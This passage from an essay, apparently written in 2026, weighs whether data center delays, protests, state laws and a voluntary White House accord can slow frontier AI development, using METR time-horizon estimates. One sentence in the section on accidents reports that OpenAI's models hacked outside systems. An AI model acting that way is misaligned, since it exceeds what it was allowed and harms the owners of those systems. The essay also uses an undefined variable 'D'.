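A blocked data center can also open in another country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries, covering construction, chips, power, taxes, revenue and the time it takes to open. In the United States, a one-year delay costs such a project about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, which is more than doubling its electricity price would cost. The loss is much less than a year's revenue because a delay postpones most of the revenue rather than eliminating it.

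In the model, the United States and the United Arab Emirates are the most attractive places to build. A one-year delay drops the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Delay is therefore highly effective against a particular project, but it also gives the developer a strong reason to go elsewhere. Chips account for most of the cost and usually arrive near the end of construction, so a company may be able to install them in another building.

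The model probably overstates how much computing would leave the country, because it ranks countries by profitability without estimating how much each could build. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's most advanced AI computing in 2025 and the European Union less than 5%, so countries that moved up the ranking could not quickly take over a large share of American projects. Most developers could also try another state before going abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative. A 100-megawatt site is also no longer large enough to train a frontier model.

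Moving computing abroad could even make AI harder to control. *The Closing Window* points out that governments can track AI chips more easily while most of the chips are in a few large data centers. If more countries hold large stocks of chips, more governments have to agree to inspections.

### Delay compared with the speed of progress

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the time horizon of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take to do it. METR estimates this using a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that it gives to both models and skilled people. By November 2026 the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

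Suppose that a delay in computing delayed capabilities by the same amount of time. With D at 12, losing 20% of computing would then mean that models could manage tasks of only about 13 hours on the day they would otherwise have reached 27. A 2% loss would leave them at about 25 hours, and a 50% loss at under 3. These reductions in capability are upper limits if algorithms keep improving at the same rate. After a 20% loss, models would still reach 27 hours, but 3.9 months late.

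METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Performance on METR's tasks is also an uncertain guide to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from the METR chart were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its internal AI use and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. A model with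 twice the time horizon is therefore not necessarily twice as useful, so months of delay are a better measure of what resistance achieves than time horizon.

Progress at Anthropic has accelerated to 1.9 times its old speed, so what used to take a year now takes a little over six months. If that speed lasts, it saves more time every year than a one-time loss of 20% of computing would add.

### Polls and protest

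Opponents could avoid these leaks by persuading governments to limit development itself. Polls suggest many Americans would approve. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, so support for a slowdown should not count as support for a ban.

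President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage. According to Ortutay and Sanders, about eight in ten adults say it is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half say the same about competing with China. But few Americans think either party handles AI better. Voters who want a slowdown therefore have no obvious party to vote for, whereas opponents of a data center can vote on the project itself.

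Protests for a pause remain small. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people at the rally in September 2026. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that hundreds marched in London on December 5 and that about 1,000 had attended a November rally by PauseAI, which campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI. Nearly as many people came to a single hearing about a data center in Monroe County, Georgia. A small movement can still succeed. The campaign against GM crops won without mass marches, though it could pressure supermarkets that had little to lose by giving in.

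Activists disagree about whether to build a broader movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes the case for copying climate campaigners, who united very different groups around the goal of less warming. Anton Leicht, a researcher quoted there, expects a mass movement on AI to end up promoting misguided proposals. A former climate activist says people worried about AI safety and other opponents of AI already disagree, for example, about data centers' water use.

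*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of teachers' and actors' unions, Christian leaders, progressive Democrats and PauseAI. Turning that support into law would be harder because the groups want different things. For example, a data center developer may satisfy people worried about their electricity bills by paying for grid upgrades, which would not limit the AI systems the owner could train there.

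### What binds developers so far

State laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, later that year. Neither law limits how quickly a company may develop more capable models.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one user calls this disclosure very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. Another replies that Anthropic's most capable models may still exceed 10²⁶. Even if they do, legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, because at the slowest estimated rate of algorithmic progress, a capability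 that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about a third as many next year.

Congress could also stop states from regulating AI, which lawyers call preemption. An attempt to do this without replacing state rules with federal ones failed in the Senate in 2025, by 99 votes to 1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Mowshowitz agrees, and would accept preemption only on the narrow points that a federal law already covers. Broad preemption would remove the veto points that opponents of frontier AI can reach most easily.

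The industry spends heavily on elections to prevent strict laws. Transformer reports that the political committee Leading the Future launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. In the Carnegie model, delaying a single 100-megawatt data center by one year costs about five times that much. The committee gained little in the 2026 midterms, but companies with this much at stake can afford to keep trying.

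The main restraint at the federal level is a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. According to Basu, the one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the administration is considering giving it legal force.

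Some developers have proposed going further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that each company adopt common limits and not cross one until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. He would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that this loss does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A company could therefore make its models more capable without getting closer to a limit based on loss alone.

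Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. These proposals are in tension with his own company's acceleration, but companies may be reluctant to slow down alone and still accept a law that slows their competitors too.

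### Is a delay worth having?

People who want governments to restrain AI can reasonably welcome even a clumsy delay. Resistance to data centers is already happening, and a few extra months might let a legislature finish a bill or researchers test a safeguard. The value of a delay depends on whether anyone uses the time. Three weeks is too short to pass most laws, and a delay that pushes chips abroad could leave governments with less control.

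Others think resistance blocks AI's benefits and leaves the main danger in place. The calculations above give this view some support. If computing is scarce, a company can limit customers' use, including that of medical researchers, while it continues using its most capable models to develop their successors. Public refusal has a similar flaw because it affects the products people can see. The criticism applies much less to a law aimed at frontier development, which could leave hospitals' use of AI and existing chatbots unrestricted.

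Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organizations will set the pace of AI's effects. An AI system might propose a new drug in a day, for example, but patients would still wait years for clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object when protecting the status quo becomes a goal in itself, citing resistance to self-driving cars as an example. They propose reforming institutions, which would mean asking how to test drugs faster rather than treating slow trials as a safeguard or an excuse.

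This fits the history of elevators and telephone exchanges, where organizations took decades to use machines that already existed. It is less reassuring about development inside companies. A company can let its model run the next experiment without anyone's approval, unlike a drug maker, which needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a drug. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) makes a partial exception for this, saying that its framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI is close to that point, partly because expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that frontier AI agents had written.

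*The Closing Window* puts more emphasis on the risk that governments will lose the option of restraint. It lists 15 ways this could happen, and the public's growing dependence on AI is only one of them. The paper rates dependence as difficult to reverse, but continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running one takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, nobody can prove that its owner has deleted every copy. Governments may not know when they have passed the point of no return, so the paper recommends acting early.

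If that is right, present opposition is valuable mainly because it might produce a law before dependence on AI grows. Delaying data centers does not by itself preserve the time to pass one, since researchers keep improving algorithms in the meantime. One weakness in the argument is that use has not yet turned into support for faster development. More than a billion people already use AI, and most Americans still say it is developing too fast. The proposed restraints should also be easier to accept because they would let people keep using existing models.

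### After a visible accident

An accident could change the forecast more than any number of local moratoria, as Fukushima did for nuclear power in Germany. The one test for AI so far is discouraging, because it produced only a voluntary agreement. Basu describes that agreement, the September accord, as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. On the day it was signed, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An accident that killed people would put far more pressure on politicians, but Germany also had a large anti-nuclear party ready to use that pressure, and the movement for an AI pause has nothing comparable.

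The kind of accident would matter too. If a chatbot gave fatal advice, legislators would probably restrict chatbots. If a criminal used a model that anyone can download to cause harm, legislators might restrict the release of such models. An accident caused by a model that a company had never released would make the best case for regulating internal development. An attack that Americans blamed on China could instead lead the government to speed up AI development.

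Fear might also set off a large social conflict before any accident happens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes forecasts in which AI gradually takes over while the public hardly reacts. People act on what they expect, as when depositors who believe that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and bring it down. The belief that very powerful AI is close could likewise provoke conflict. This is a good reason not to assume that protests will stay small, but it does not show how likely such a conflict is or who would win.

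The possibility that a serious accident leads to a binding limit on AI development matters even if it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such an accident in the next few years, a 30% chance that it leads to a limit, and that the limit delays companies by a year. These invented figures give an expected delay of 0.2 × 0.3 × 12, or about 0.7 months, which is roughly the same as the delay from local data center moratoria so far. But the moratoria almost certainly cause a delay of a few weeks, while the accident scenario has a 94% chance of no delay and a 6% chance of a full year.
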